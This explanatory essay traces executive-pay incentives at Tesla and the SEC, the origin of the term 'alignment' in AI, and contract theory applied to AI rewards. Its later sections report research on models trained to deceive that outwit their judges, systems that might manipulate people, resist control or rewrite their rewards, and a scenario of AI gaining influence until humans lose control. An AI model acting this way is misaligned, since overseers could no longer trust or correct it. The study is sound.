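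| Musk's stake at the time | 21.9% | 12.4%, or 18.1% with the 2018 options |
| Market value for the last tranche | 650 billion dollars | 8.5 trillion dollars |
| Position in late 2026 | All earned, and exercised in June 2026 | None of the 12 tranches earned |

The first milestone in the 2025 award is a market value of 2 trillion dollars. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 3.95 billion shares outstanding in October, so at that value one tranche would be worth about 18 billion dollars. Musk gets nothing until Tesla reaches both the milestone and an operating target, and then he gets the whole tranche. Jensen warned about this kind of jump in bonuses. A rise in the whole stock market also helps Tesla reach the milestone, so the award pays for luck. In the award's favour, it includes the remedy Edmans recommends, because Musk must hold the shares for five years after earning them, with limited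 exceptions, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk's re-election, $158 bn pay*.

Musk has said that his main concern is control of the company, so the dispute is partly about votes, which pay-performance sensitivity doesn't measure. The unearned shares vote in proportion to everyone else's, so they give him no extra say until he earns them. He exercised the 2018 options on 16 June 2026 and received 286.4 million restricted shares. According to The Standard's *Tesla asks shareholders to re-elect Musk, Denholm and Straubel*, they become his outright in January 2028 if he is still one of Tesla's leaders then. Pay for work he had finished by 2023 therefore now gives him a reason to stay.

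Tesla reported 158 billion dollars of pay for Musk in 2025, but his realised pay was zero, and 26 billion of the reported total was an interim award that Tesla later voided. Shareholders approved the company's executive pay in an advisory vote at the annual meeting on 3 December 2026, over the opposition of the Californian public pension fund and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, according to The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting*. *95,6 % pour Elon Musk, 75,6 % pour Robyn Denholm*, on the enthusiasts' site Tesla Mag, puts the vote in favour at 86.6 percent, up from 78.7 percent a year earlier.

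Tesla only partly fits Bebchuk and Fried's account. The chair of its compensation committee joined SpaceX's board in February 2026, which is the sort of tie they would point to. But there is no camouflage, since the size of Musk's award is public and shareholders have repeatedly approved his pay.

A shareholder like Tornetta would now find it harder to sue. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, and in May 2025 it used a new Texas law to adopt a bylaw that lets only holders of at least 3 percent of its shares sue on the company's behalf. That is now about 119 million shares, worth more than $40 billion at the April 2026 price. In September 2026, investors in three other suits against Tesla and Musk asked the Delaware Supreme Court to keep their cases in Delaware, after a Chancery judge had ruled that they belonged in Texas (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep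 Cases In State*).

### What must companies disclose?

Shareholders who can't easily sue depend more on disclosure and votes. In 2006 the SEC overhauled its 1992 pay rules and introduced a long narrative, the Compensation Discussion and Analysis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required advisory votes on pay, comparisons of the chief executive's pay with the median employee's and of pay with performance, and policies for recovering pay awarded in error.

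On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to cut much of this back. Companies would usually report the pay of two executives instead of five or more. The narrative would have to cover only three topics, and companies would report perquisites only above 150,000 dollars a year, up from 10,000. Companies would also have more freedom to decide what counts as a perquisite. They must now generally disclose an executive's personal use of a company aircraft even when a security policy requires it. The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* lists this among the examples the SEC would withdraw, so shareholders could find it harder to learn about perquisites like Jensen and Meckling's jet.

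Other parts of the proposal should help. One new table would show what executives were granted and another what they earned, with options counted in the year of exercise. Readers could then see that an executive with 158 billion dollars of reported pay had received nothing. Shorter narratives may do no harm, given what Burduli and Kramer found about padding. Bebchuk and Fried's theory gives a reason to worry about the rest of the proposal, since outrage can restrain only the pay that people can see.

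The proposal is not final. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under the existing rules. If the SEC adopts the changes in 2027, companies whose fiscal year ends in December could follow the new rules from 2028 and would have to follow them from 2029.

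## How did the word "alignment" reach AI?

Computer scientists took up mechanism design in the early 1990s, about twenty years before anyone called a problem in AI "alignment". The idea of choosing payoffs so that a program serves someone else's purpose therefore has a separate history from the word, and there is much better evidence for that history than for where the word came from.

### Software agents with payoffs

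In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied programs that negotiate for different owners. Two postmen's programs, for example, might exchange letters so that neither postman has to cross town. A program can sometimes get a better exchange by hiding a letter or inventing one that doesn't exist. Rosenschein and Zlotkin looked for negotiating rules that would remove the gain from such lies, as Hurwicz had for traders.

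Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen gave this kind of work a name in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (1999). One of their problems was to send a message across a network whose links belong to different people, each of whom knows the cost of using their own link. They solved it with Clarke's playground rule, but paid the owners instead of charging them. Nisan and Ronen added the question of how well a computer can do under such rules. For dividing tasks among machines, they proved that no fixed rule that makes honesty the best choice can guarantee a finishing time less than twice the shortest possible.

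In both studies each program serves its owner faithfully, and the conflict is between the owners.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied a case with only one owner. Their agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and they asked how to reward each agent so that the whole team does well. For example, several rovers might photograph rocks on Mars, with the team scoring one point for each different rock. One rover photographs 10 rocks, but the others have already covered 7 of them. If it gets a point for every rock it photographs, it will stay where it is, even if it could find 5 new ones elsewhere. Wolpert and Tumer instead rewarded each agent with the team's score minus the score the team would have had without it. The rover now gets 3 points if it stays and 5 if it moves, and moving also raises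 the team's score by 2. As in Clarke's rule, the agent can't influence the amount subtracted.

This group's papers described such rewards as aligned with the team's, so by the early 2000s some AI researchers were already using the word for the relation between one agent's reward and a larger goal.

### A passenger and her car

Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, a paper for a symposium on safe learning agents, took the principal-agent problem from economics, described it as one of "delegation in the absence of trust", and made the principal a user and the agent a machine. Daniel Shapiro knew both fields, with a doctorate in management science and engineering from Stanford and a master's degree in AI from MIT, according to SERC's short biography, *Daniel Shapiro*.

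The hardware shop's owner and manager both know what a profit is. A passenger in a self-driving car cares whether she feels sick, but the car can detect only things like speed, distance and braking. Shapiro and Shachter called this the lack of a common problem frame and proved that a designer can always overcome it.

In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (2003), Shapiro and Gervasio described how to align an agent's reward with its user's welfare. The designer first ensures that the agent can affect the user's welfare only through things that count in the agent's own reward. They called this structural value alignment. The designer then sets the reward for each situation the agent can perceive equal to the user's average welfare in that situation. This produces functional value alignment, in which the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer.

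Suppose a ride is worth 10 to the passenger if she feels well and −20 if she is sick. She gets sick on 5 percent of smooth rides and 30 percent of rides with hard braking. A smooth ride is then worth 8.5 to her on average and a hard-braking ride is worth 1, so the designer uses these numbers as the car's rewards. If the chance of hard braking is 20 percent on the motorway and 60 percent on the town road, the car's expected reward is 7 for the motorway and 4 for the town road. These are also the average values of the two routes to the passenger, so the car takes the route that is better for her, the motorway, although it has no information about nausea.

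In general, write *a* for the agent's action, *x* for what its reward counts and *U* for the user's welfare. The designer sets the reward *R*(*x*) equal to E[*U* | *x*], the average of *U* when the agent observes *x*. If the action affects *U* only through *x*, then

E[U | a] = Σₓ P(x | a) · E[U | x] = Σₓ P(x | a) · R(x) = E[R | a].

The action with the highest expected reward is therefore also the best one for the user. The first step fails if the car can upset the passenger in a way its reward leaves out. For instance, it might swerve to avoid braking, and swerving makes her sick too. The remedy is to give the car a sensor for sideways motion and include that motion in its reward.

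The proof works for any user and any agent because, at worst, *x* can include everything the agent does and observes. But the designer would then have to find out how the user feels about an enormous number of situations. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledged this and were looking for ways to reduce the work. They hoped the result would make people more willing to trust autonomous machines, since the designer can know, before the machine starts learning, that it will do all it can for the user. They called this the "be all you can be" guarantee.

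Another of their results shows why a designer might want such a guarantee. A single program learned to drive on a simulated motorway under four different rewards. The "goldfish driver" lost points for every change of speed or lane, as if it had a fishbowl in the car. Nothing in its reward called for following other cars closely, but it did so more than the other three drivers, because a driver who avoids changing speed tends to creep up on the car ahead.

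In the first section's terms, Shapiro and Shachter linked the agent's payoff to the user's. Because their agent pursues only its reward, this link also makes it want what the user wants, as far as it can perceive that. A shop manager with a 40 percent share of the profit, by contrast, still wants her evenings free. Ross needed a fee that would make the agent's satisfaction a rescaled version of the principal's, but the designer of a machine can specify the agent's satisfaction directly.

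A 2004 follow-up treated the risk of autonomous systems as a failure of communication and proposed a method for building agents that "provably act in their users' best interests". Few people noticed either paper. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, answering *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, counted 18 citations of the 2002 paper. The phrase "value alignment" returned twelve years later and reached a much larger audience.

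### Five weeks in 2014

Until then, the most common name for the problem among the people most worried about it was "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky had adopted it at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit he founded in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Burden and colleagues (2023) report in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that he meant an AI whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which called the difficulty "the control problem".

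Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote *Of myths and moonshine* for the website Edge on 14 November 2014. He argued that a machine could make excellent decisions by its own standard and still do harm, because its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". If the rule includes only some of the things people care about, the machine will often push the others to extremes, much as the shop manager stopped looking after customers when only sales earned her a bonus. Russell compared the problem to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. He called for AI that is "provably aligned with human values" and referred to "the value alignment problem".

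Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford quoted the essay on its website as a description of its own position. The wording was still new to outsiders the following spring, when Quanta Magazine's interviewer asked Russell what "provably aligned" meant (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015).

MIRI changed its vocabulary in the same weeks. Its draft research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The agenda was published in December as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which defines an aligned system as a smarter-than-human one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

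Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalled that Russell had suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. A fuller account from MIRI's side, which followed a conversation with Yudkowsky, adds that Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace "Friendly AI" and disliked "control problem", and that Russell proposed "the alignment problem" when they talked. Nate Soares, then at MIRI, said this account didn't quite match his memory but might be better than nothing. The article *AI alignment* on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas, also credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem".

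Russell apparently disagrees. Someone who had hosted a talk by him asked, and reported that Russell said he did not coin the name. Both reports can be true, because Russell may have suggested a word he took from someone else or thought too ordinary to count as a coinage. He may also have meant that he did not coin the shorter name "AI alignment", which MIRI preferred.

Dalrymple gives a different order, in which Bensinger picked up the phrase from Russell's essay. The dates of MIRI's drafts fit either version, but they make it unlikely that MIRI had settled on the word long before the essay, since its draft still used the old name three weeks earlier. MIRI had already used the adjective before the phrase became a name in November. Its earlier drafts included the phrase "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", and some of its older papers mentioned in passing AI aligned with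 human values.

### What the word was for

MIRI chose "alignment" because it thought "Friendly AI" sounded as if the whole problem were giving a machine the right values, and it wanted a more neutral term that also covered keeping the machine under control. It dropped "value" from "value alignment" partly for the same reason, and partly because the longer phrase could suggest that humans and machines each have values that somebody must reconcile.

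The Arbital article objects to the term "control problem" because it suggests wrestling with a rocket that is already pointing the wrong way. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose writing did much to spread the new term, said that people who discussed alignment always compared it to pointing. The metaphor was mechanical, like lining up the wheels of a car, and nobody in these discussions seems to have mentioned pay.

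Christiano adopted the new word at Bensinger's suggestion and renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment* some time between 2016 and 2018. In 2018 he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is aligned. MIRI's definition was broader, and some people complained that Christiano had narrowed a name that belonged to the whole field. He replied that most people were already using it his way. Both definitions are closer to the shared wants described in the first section than to what economists usually meant by the word, since neither involves what the machine earns.

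The name spread quickly in 2018. The researcher Rohin Shah started an *Alignment Newsletter* in April, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened in July. The AI company OpenAI set up an alignment team, and its competitor DeepMind published papers under the same heading. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. Dalrymple concludes that nearly every current use of the word descends at least partly from MIRI. Russell went back to "control" and "provably beneficial" AI.

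### Sociologists, dungeons and managers

The linguist Mark Liberman proposed two other sources in July 2025. Language Log's *Alignment* suggests that the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons helped to give the word its wider meanings. The first edition, in 1974, had players choose whether a character was lawful, neutral or chaotic, and a later version added good and evil. A reader traced this use to an earlier war game, *Chainmail*, in which a creature's alignment was the side it would fight for. Many AI researchers must have played such games, and describing a machine's "alignment" as good or bad does resemble the way the game describes characters. But nobody involved in the naming has mentioned the game.

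Liberman's second candidate, in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, is a 1976 article by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt. They used "aligning actions" for the excuses, apologies and disclaimers with which people repair the gap between what they do and what their culture expects. Liberman thinks this is exactly the sense that AI researchers now use, because both concern a mismatch between conduct and norms. But someone who apologises for arriving late restores alignment in the sociologists' sense without changing what they did, whereas AI researchers want the behaviour itself to change. Stokes and Hewitt's idea better describes the companies that explained their incentive plans to shareholders and never used them. Liberman found no citation of the article in Yudkowsky's work and presumed that Yudkowsky took "alignment" from the normal language of intellectual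 discussion.

Data on scholarly texts support that explanation. Liberman counted search results for texts containing "alignment" and, to allow for the growth of the literature, texts containing "results". In 1970–74 there were about ten texts with "results" for every one with "alignment". By 2010–14, just before the AI usage took hold, "alignment" was more common, with 1.22 million texts against 760,000 for "results". Many of the "alignment" texts are presumably about DNA sequences or machine parts, so the count shows only that the word had become common. Managers had also made it part of office talk. When one of Liberman's readers, who works in tech, raised a concern with a manager, the manager replied, "I am totally aligned with you".

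### Did the word come from economics?

In June 2021 The New York Times' *If 'All Models Are Wrong,' Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?* stated that the term "alignment problem" came from economics, where it described incentives that fail to match our goals. The passage introduces Christian's book and gives no evidence or source for the claim, which would be valuable testimony if Christian heard it from Russell.

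None of Russell, Bensinger or Yudkowsky seems to have said that the word came from economics. Russell did write about economics in the same period. In an answer for Edge soon after his 2014 essay, he complained that AI had followed operations research, statistics "and even economics" in treating the utility function as given from outside. He also noted that one method for learning people's values from their behaviour resembles a technique economists use. In lecture slides headed "Value alignment", he wrote of human "payoff", a term from game theory. But when he explained a "failure of value alignment" in an essay for OpenMind, he drew on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose slightly different from the one we meant.

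The nearest thing to a first-hand link between "alignment" and agency theory is Christiano's recollection of an email in which Bensinger proposed the word to him. As Christiano recalled, Bensinger said it referred to what Bostrom had called the "second principal-agent problem", the one between AI developers and the AI they build. So at least one of the people who promoted the name connected it with agency theory, but as Christiano remembers the email, Bensinger did not explain where the word came from.

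Later works make the connection explicitly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared AI alignment with the economics of contracts, and the dissertation *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* uses both terms in its title. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reformulated the problem using the principal-agent framework. All three appeared after the name had begun to spread, so they can't show where it came from.

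The documents establish that in 2002 an AI paper took the problem from economics and called the solution "value alignment", and that Russell and MIRI both adopted "alignment" as a name within a few weeks of each other in late 2014. Russell probably suggested it to MIRI, since Bensinger remembers this and Yudkowsky's circle credited Russell, though Soares's reservation and Russell's denial leave some doubt about the details.

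We can only guess whether Russell had read Shapiro and Shachter. Dalrymple thinks it plausible that their paper influenced him, and equally possible that it didn't. Russell used the same phrase as Shapiro and Shachter and shared their ambition to prove that an agent serves its user, which suggests a link. But their paper has only 18 citations, and anyone who wanted a machine's goals to match human values could easily have put those two words together.

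An indirect debt to economics is more plausible. By 2014 companies had been telling shareholders for about twenty years that pay aligned executives' interests with theirs, and *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* uses the same construction. In July 2016 MIRI published a new agenda that used "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators", a phrase that would fit a proxy statement if "operators" were changed to "shareholders". The writers need not have had executives in mind, since the phrase was ordinary English by then.

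## What did AI researchers take from agency theory and contract theory?

Some AI researchers have borrowed openly from economic theory. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing a contract with designing a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training.

Their starting point is the incomplete contract, which does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the agreement doesn't mention these exceptions. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, so that the agent's best choice was always the one the principal wanted. Economists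 and lawyers have long thought that nobody can write one.

### Why rewards have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons why a reward function fails to match what its designer values.

| Why contracts have gaps | The counterpart in a reward function |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the circumstance | The designer didn't foresee a side effect |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Further engineering costs too much |
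| A court could not observe or verify the matter | No known method can teach the system to respond to it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward later |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects a third party to fill it |
| One side gains by keeping quiet | The designer deliberately withholds information, or a future system might do so to protect its reward |

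The last pair matches least closely, because machines do not yet negotiate their rewards the way people negotiate contracts. But designers do sometimes leave things out on purpose. For instance, a system trained on computer-generated images may do better on real photographs if its designer hides from it which kind of image it is given.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore look for the imperfect reward that causes the least trouble, as economists do with contracts.

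They raise an objection to the comparison. The shop manager came to the job with her own wants, but an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so it seems to need no incentive to serve him. They answer that the system works towards the reward the designer wrote, which may differ from the one he had in mind. Where the two differ, the system can score well while serving him badly, which is a conflict of interest even though nobody intended one. They call ordinary systems in this position "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for possible future systems that might manipulate people or rewrite their own rewards. Their answer works well for a system that chooses whatever scores highest, but less well for one whose training on a reward has left it with habits or goals of some other kind.

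### Selling the firm to a machine

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody has to decide what happens. In the 1980s, economists including Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman argued that ownership should go to the party whose decisions in such situations matter most. If that party is the agent, the principal should sell her the firm, much as the shop owner could rent his manager the shop and let her keep the profit.

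Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that selling the firm to an AI system would mean giving it the true human utility function, which nobody can write down. As a practical substitute, they suggest rewarding a system partly for the wider results of its work. A program that tags photographs on a social network could earn reward for correct tags and also for the network's size, advertising revenue, success in recruiting staff and lack of bad publicity. They mention a Google system that tagged Black people as gorillas. A reward for correct tags might count this as one more wrong label, but the error probably hurt all the wider measures.

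This proposal has the same problem as stock options for ordinary employees, discussed in earlier sections. A single tag barely affects a company's revenue, so the system could learn very little from the wider measures about whether it had tagged well. The shop lease works because the manager's decisions account for much of the profit.

Their use of multitasking is more convincing. A designer may think of "get coffee" as one task when it is two, getting coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Similarly, it is easy to reward a self-driving car for speed but hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge. Holmström and Milgrom's model then implies that the designer should weaken the reward for speed, even if he can measure speed perfectly.

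Risk, the older reason for weak incentives, mostly does not carry over to AI. The shop owner gives his manager only part of the profit because the manager dislikes risking her income. A program that maximises its average reward is indifferent to risk, so in the linear model *r* is zero and the best share is 1, however noisy the result.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in 1997 that an agent who expects the principal to overrule her has less reason to find out what the options are. The principal can therefore gain by staying uninformed, because that makes his promise not to interfere believable. Applied to AI systems that might resist control, this means that the information people need for oversight may also change how the systems behave.

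The other idea comes from Michael Spence's work on job applicants, who can use a degree to signal ability if studying is harder for less able people. Similarly, a system loses little by letting a human choose if its goals match the human's, and more if they don't, so its willingness to ask might be evidence of alignment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a clever system could exploit this by asking often about matters where it agrees with people and acting alone on the rest.

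### The worker and the vase

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" starts its main argument from an example in earlier AI research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns reward for each box it delivers. Later somebody puts a vase of water in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase.

Now suppose the owner hires a person instead, on a contract that pays per box and also says nothing about vases. She walks around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that she does so because the written terms are only part of the contract. If she broke the vase, a court might make her pay for it, her employer might dismiss her, other people might think less of her, and she might feel ashamed. The law and customs around the contract fill its gaps, and both parties know this when they sign.

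A general rule against disturbing things would not achieve the same result. If the boxes held medical equipment that injured people needed at once, nobody would care about the vase, unless those people held it sacred and believed that breaking it would make recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the machine to predict what the people around it would treat as wrong, rather than apply one community's built-in values. The machine would count a predicted wrong against an action even where its reward doesn't cover it.

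This is a conjecture and a research programme, with no experiment to support it. Part of it now looks easier than it did in 2018. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a position paper co-written by Gillian Hadfield, notes that large language models pick up many signals about norms from their training text. Such a model can predict that people mind about broken vases. It is harder to make the model give that information weight when a reward favours ignoring it.

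### How much can an agent cost you?

If AI systems are agents in the economists' sense, results from economics might show how dangerous they are. Paul Christiano had described two ways in which advanced AI could go wrong. In one, society gets better and better at pursuing goals it can measure, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, until those goals differ greatly from what people want. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves, and people eventually lose control of them.

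The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this does not fit what economists know about agents. Agents can earn agency rents, which are extra income they get because the principal can't see everything they do or know. Myerson's diligent manager, who has to receive 60 on average from a project to keep him honest, earns a rent if his time is worth less than 60. Hanson thinks it plausible that such rents, and the value principals lose when agents serve them badly, grow roughly in proportion to the activity. On that assumption, if AI doubles what people get, the losses double too, and people still come out ahead.

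He also pointed out that standard models already assume perfectly rational agents and usually find modest rents. The literature attributes these rents to hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, risk aversion and collusion among agents, but not to intelligence. He asked the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers. It is far from obvious that the king would do worse with cleverer ones.

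However, the models' assumptions rule out disaster. The principal usually knows every action open to the agent and writes the contract accordingly. He can also choose to hire nobody, so he never expects to end up worse off than he would without an agent. Suppose the shop's manager can save 20,000 a year by pouring old solvents into the stream behind the shop, and the owner has never thought of this. The manager's 40 percent share gives her 8,000, and the owner later faces a cleaning bill of 500,000. An economist can write that model in a few lines, but the result follows at once from the assumption that the owner overlooked something. The economist Daniel Garrett suggested that this may be why the literature pays such cases little attention, and said that nobody should read that lack of attention as showing that they can't happen.

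Models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent are also rare. Christiano argued against Hanson that the standard models assume both are infinitely clever. He expected that a principal who can't follow his agent's reasoning would lose about as much as one who lacks the agent's information. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of hidden information, mainly about the agent's ability and effort, cause trouble, and that the few models with limited principals don't show huge extra rents.

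Christiano's main reply was that ordinary rents would be enough to cause the harm he feared, because they would gradually make AI systems rich and influential. People might become wealthier and still have less and less say over the future, and they could end up worse off in absolute terms if there were a conflict. In his version of Hanson's example, the young king suffers when the neighbouring king gets much cleverer advisers, because he then has to defer more and more to his own advisers to keep up.

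In *and the ai would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong objected to a different assumption, that somebody enforces the contract. The models rarely include advisers who depose the king. This is a fair criticism of the models, but it doesn't show that clever advisers are more dangerous. A commenter noted that the useful comparison would be between how often child and adult rulers lose their thrones.

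Hanson is right that the literature doesn't support the idea that smarter agents are worse agents. But it doesn't offer much reassurance either, because the feared cases involve actions the principal has not imagined or can't punish, and most of the models exclude both. The dispute depends on how likely such actions are, which principal-agent models can't calculate because they have to assume it.

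### Whose interests?

Hanson and Christiano mostly treat humanity as one principal. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, begin by noting that an AI system usually works for somebody in particular. They call a system directly aligned if its goals match its operator's, and socially aligned if they match the goals of society, counting everyone the system affects.

In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias. The program learns to infer race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted didn't get what he wanted. In another example, Mark's program maximises the time people spend on a social network. He learns that it is making politics more polarised and changes nothing. This is a failure of social alignment, since the program does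 exactly what Mark wants.

Economists would call the polarisation an externality, a harm to people who never agreed to it. Jensen and Meckling's entrepreneur, who gambled with $100 million of borrowed money, harmed his lenders in a similar way, although he was perfectly aligned with the shareholders. Better direct alignment can therefore make things worse for others.

Korinek and Balwit also note that economists using agency theory take the agent's goals as given and look for rewards and penalties, while AI researchers try to choose the goals. They think this difference is smaller than it looks. Programmers are limited by their tools, much as an employer is limited by a worker's dislike of effort, and people do sometimes change what others want, as parents do with children and officers with soldiers.

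Social alignment requires some account of what society wants, which may not exist. If three voters rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Arrow proved in 1950 that, under conditions most people would find reasonable, no method of combining individual rankings except dictatorship avoids every such problem. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a weaker requirement. If nearly everyone ranks A above both B and C but people disagree about B and C, a system is socially aligned as long as it never picks B or C over A. This is workable, but it doesn't settle the contested choices, which they leave to politics and law.

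LaCroix goes further and makes the question of whose interests count part of the definition of the problem. In his account an AI system can be misaligned along three axes:

- objectives, when the system's formal goal is a poor stand-in for the real one,
- information, when people can't see or check what the system does,
- principals, when the people with a stake in the system want different things.

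Software meant to predict crime learns from arrest records, which partly measure where the police already patrol. More patrols produce more arrests, so the next version of the software sends more police to the same streets. The residents are best placed to report the error but have the least access to the people who could correct it.

LaCroix infers that alignment gets harder as systems become more general and more widely used. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had a narrow goal and few people with competing interests in it, while a chatbot serves millions of people who disagree. He presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem, and supports it with examples rather than measurements.

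LaCroix says the problem can arise either when objectives diverge or when information is unequal. In the economists' version, as the Royal Swedish Academy describes it, both conditions are necessary, because an agent who wants exactly what the principal wants doesn't need to be monitored. A perfectly faithful system could still make mistakes that nobody catches, but economists would treat those as errors within a team, like the ones Marschak and Radner studied. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because better incentives can't fix honest mistakes.

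He also argues that nobody can measure misalignment for complex goals, because anyone with a reliable measure could use it as the goal. This is too strong, since a measure that works for occasional checks can fail as a target. An inspector can also find a fake bank account without a measure of good service.

### Getting honest answers out of language models

Most work of 2025 and 2026 that uses these tools concerns large language models. Developers commonly train them by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that the chance that people prefer answer 1 is

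exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)].

If the scores are 2 and 1, people should prefer the first answer about 73 percent of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Stanczak and colleagues treat the model's action and its reward as a contract, with the developer or user as the principal. The contract is incomplete because the ratings cover only a few of the situations the model will meet. A rule against "harmful bias", for instance, leaves both words undefined. They even say that a model whose training fails to reach the desired behaviour has rejected the contract. This comparison fails because a language model in training, unlike the shop manager, cannot refuse a bad offer and work elsewhere.

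Mechanism design fits human raters better, because they have interests of their own. Suppose three raters want a chatbot's caution set at 2, 3 and 10 on a numerical scale. If the developer uses the average, the setting is 5, but the third rater can get the 10 she wants by claiming 25. If the developer uses the median, the setting is 3 and no rater can gain by lying. But the squared distances from the raters' preferred settings add up to 50 at a setting of 3, compared with 38 at 5, so removing the incentive to lie makes the setting fit their preferences less well in this example. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the same trade-off between incentive compatibility and the quality of the trained model in research on rater feedback. It also describes schemes that adapt Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments for cases where several parties each want to influence the model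 in their own favor.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to the models' own answers. They use peer prediction, which economists devised to get honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. Several models answer a question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely it is that one of them, the target, gave a particular answer, and then estimates again after seeing the answer of another, the source. The source's score is

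log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

An answer earns a high score if it helps the expert predict what the others said.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely to be right, and each model privately gets it right 80 percent of the time. Two honest models agree 68 percent of the time, so the expert's estimate that the target gave the source's answer rises from 50 to 68 percent. The source gains 0.31 if the target agrees and loses 0.45 if it doesn't. If the others are honest and the expert expects honesty, the source's average score is

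- 0.07 if it reports its real answer,
- −0.07 if it always gives the same answer,
- −0.21 if it always reports the opposite of what it believes.

The paper's first theorem, a known result, establishes Bayesian incentive compatibility. If all the models and experts share the same background beliefs, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff.

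The second theorem is new and does not assume shared beliefs. It shows that honesty is still nearly the best choice if there are enough models and experts. For the two-answer question above, if the paper's two measures of how far beliefs can vary add up to 1, about 1,310 models and the same number of experts are enough to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.05, with 95 percent probability. Fewer may be enough, since the theorem doesn't give a minimum. But the training experiment used four copies of one model, so its results have to be judged without relying on this theorem.

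Qiu and colleagues report encouraging results. They started with a model that had been deliberately trained to deceive and had 8 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They scored answers by peer prediction, then trained the model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. They also compared peer prediction with the usual method of having one language model judge another. When a deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of its judge, the judge did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction got better at detecting deception as the size gap widened, including at gaps of more than 100 times.

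The method rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. If every model has learned the same false statement, a model that repeats it scores well.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) claims the stronger property, that honesty is a dominant strategy. Its score depends on the square of the determinant of a table that records how often two models give each combination of answers. For the two models above, the table has 0.34 in each cell where they agree and 0.16 in each where they differ, so the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If one of them flips a random fifth of its answers, the determinant falls to 0.054. Misreporting by the other model multiplies the determinant by a fixed factor whatever the first one does, so the first still has nothing to gain by lying. However, a model that swaps the two answers every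 time scores as well as an honest one, because swapping changes only the determinant's sign, which squaring removes.

### Deals and delegation

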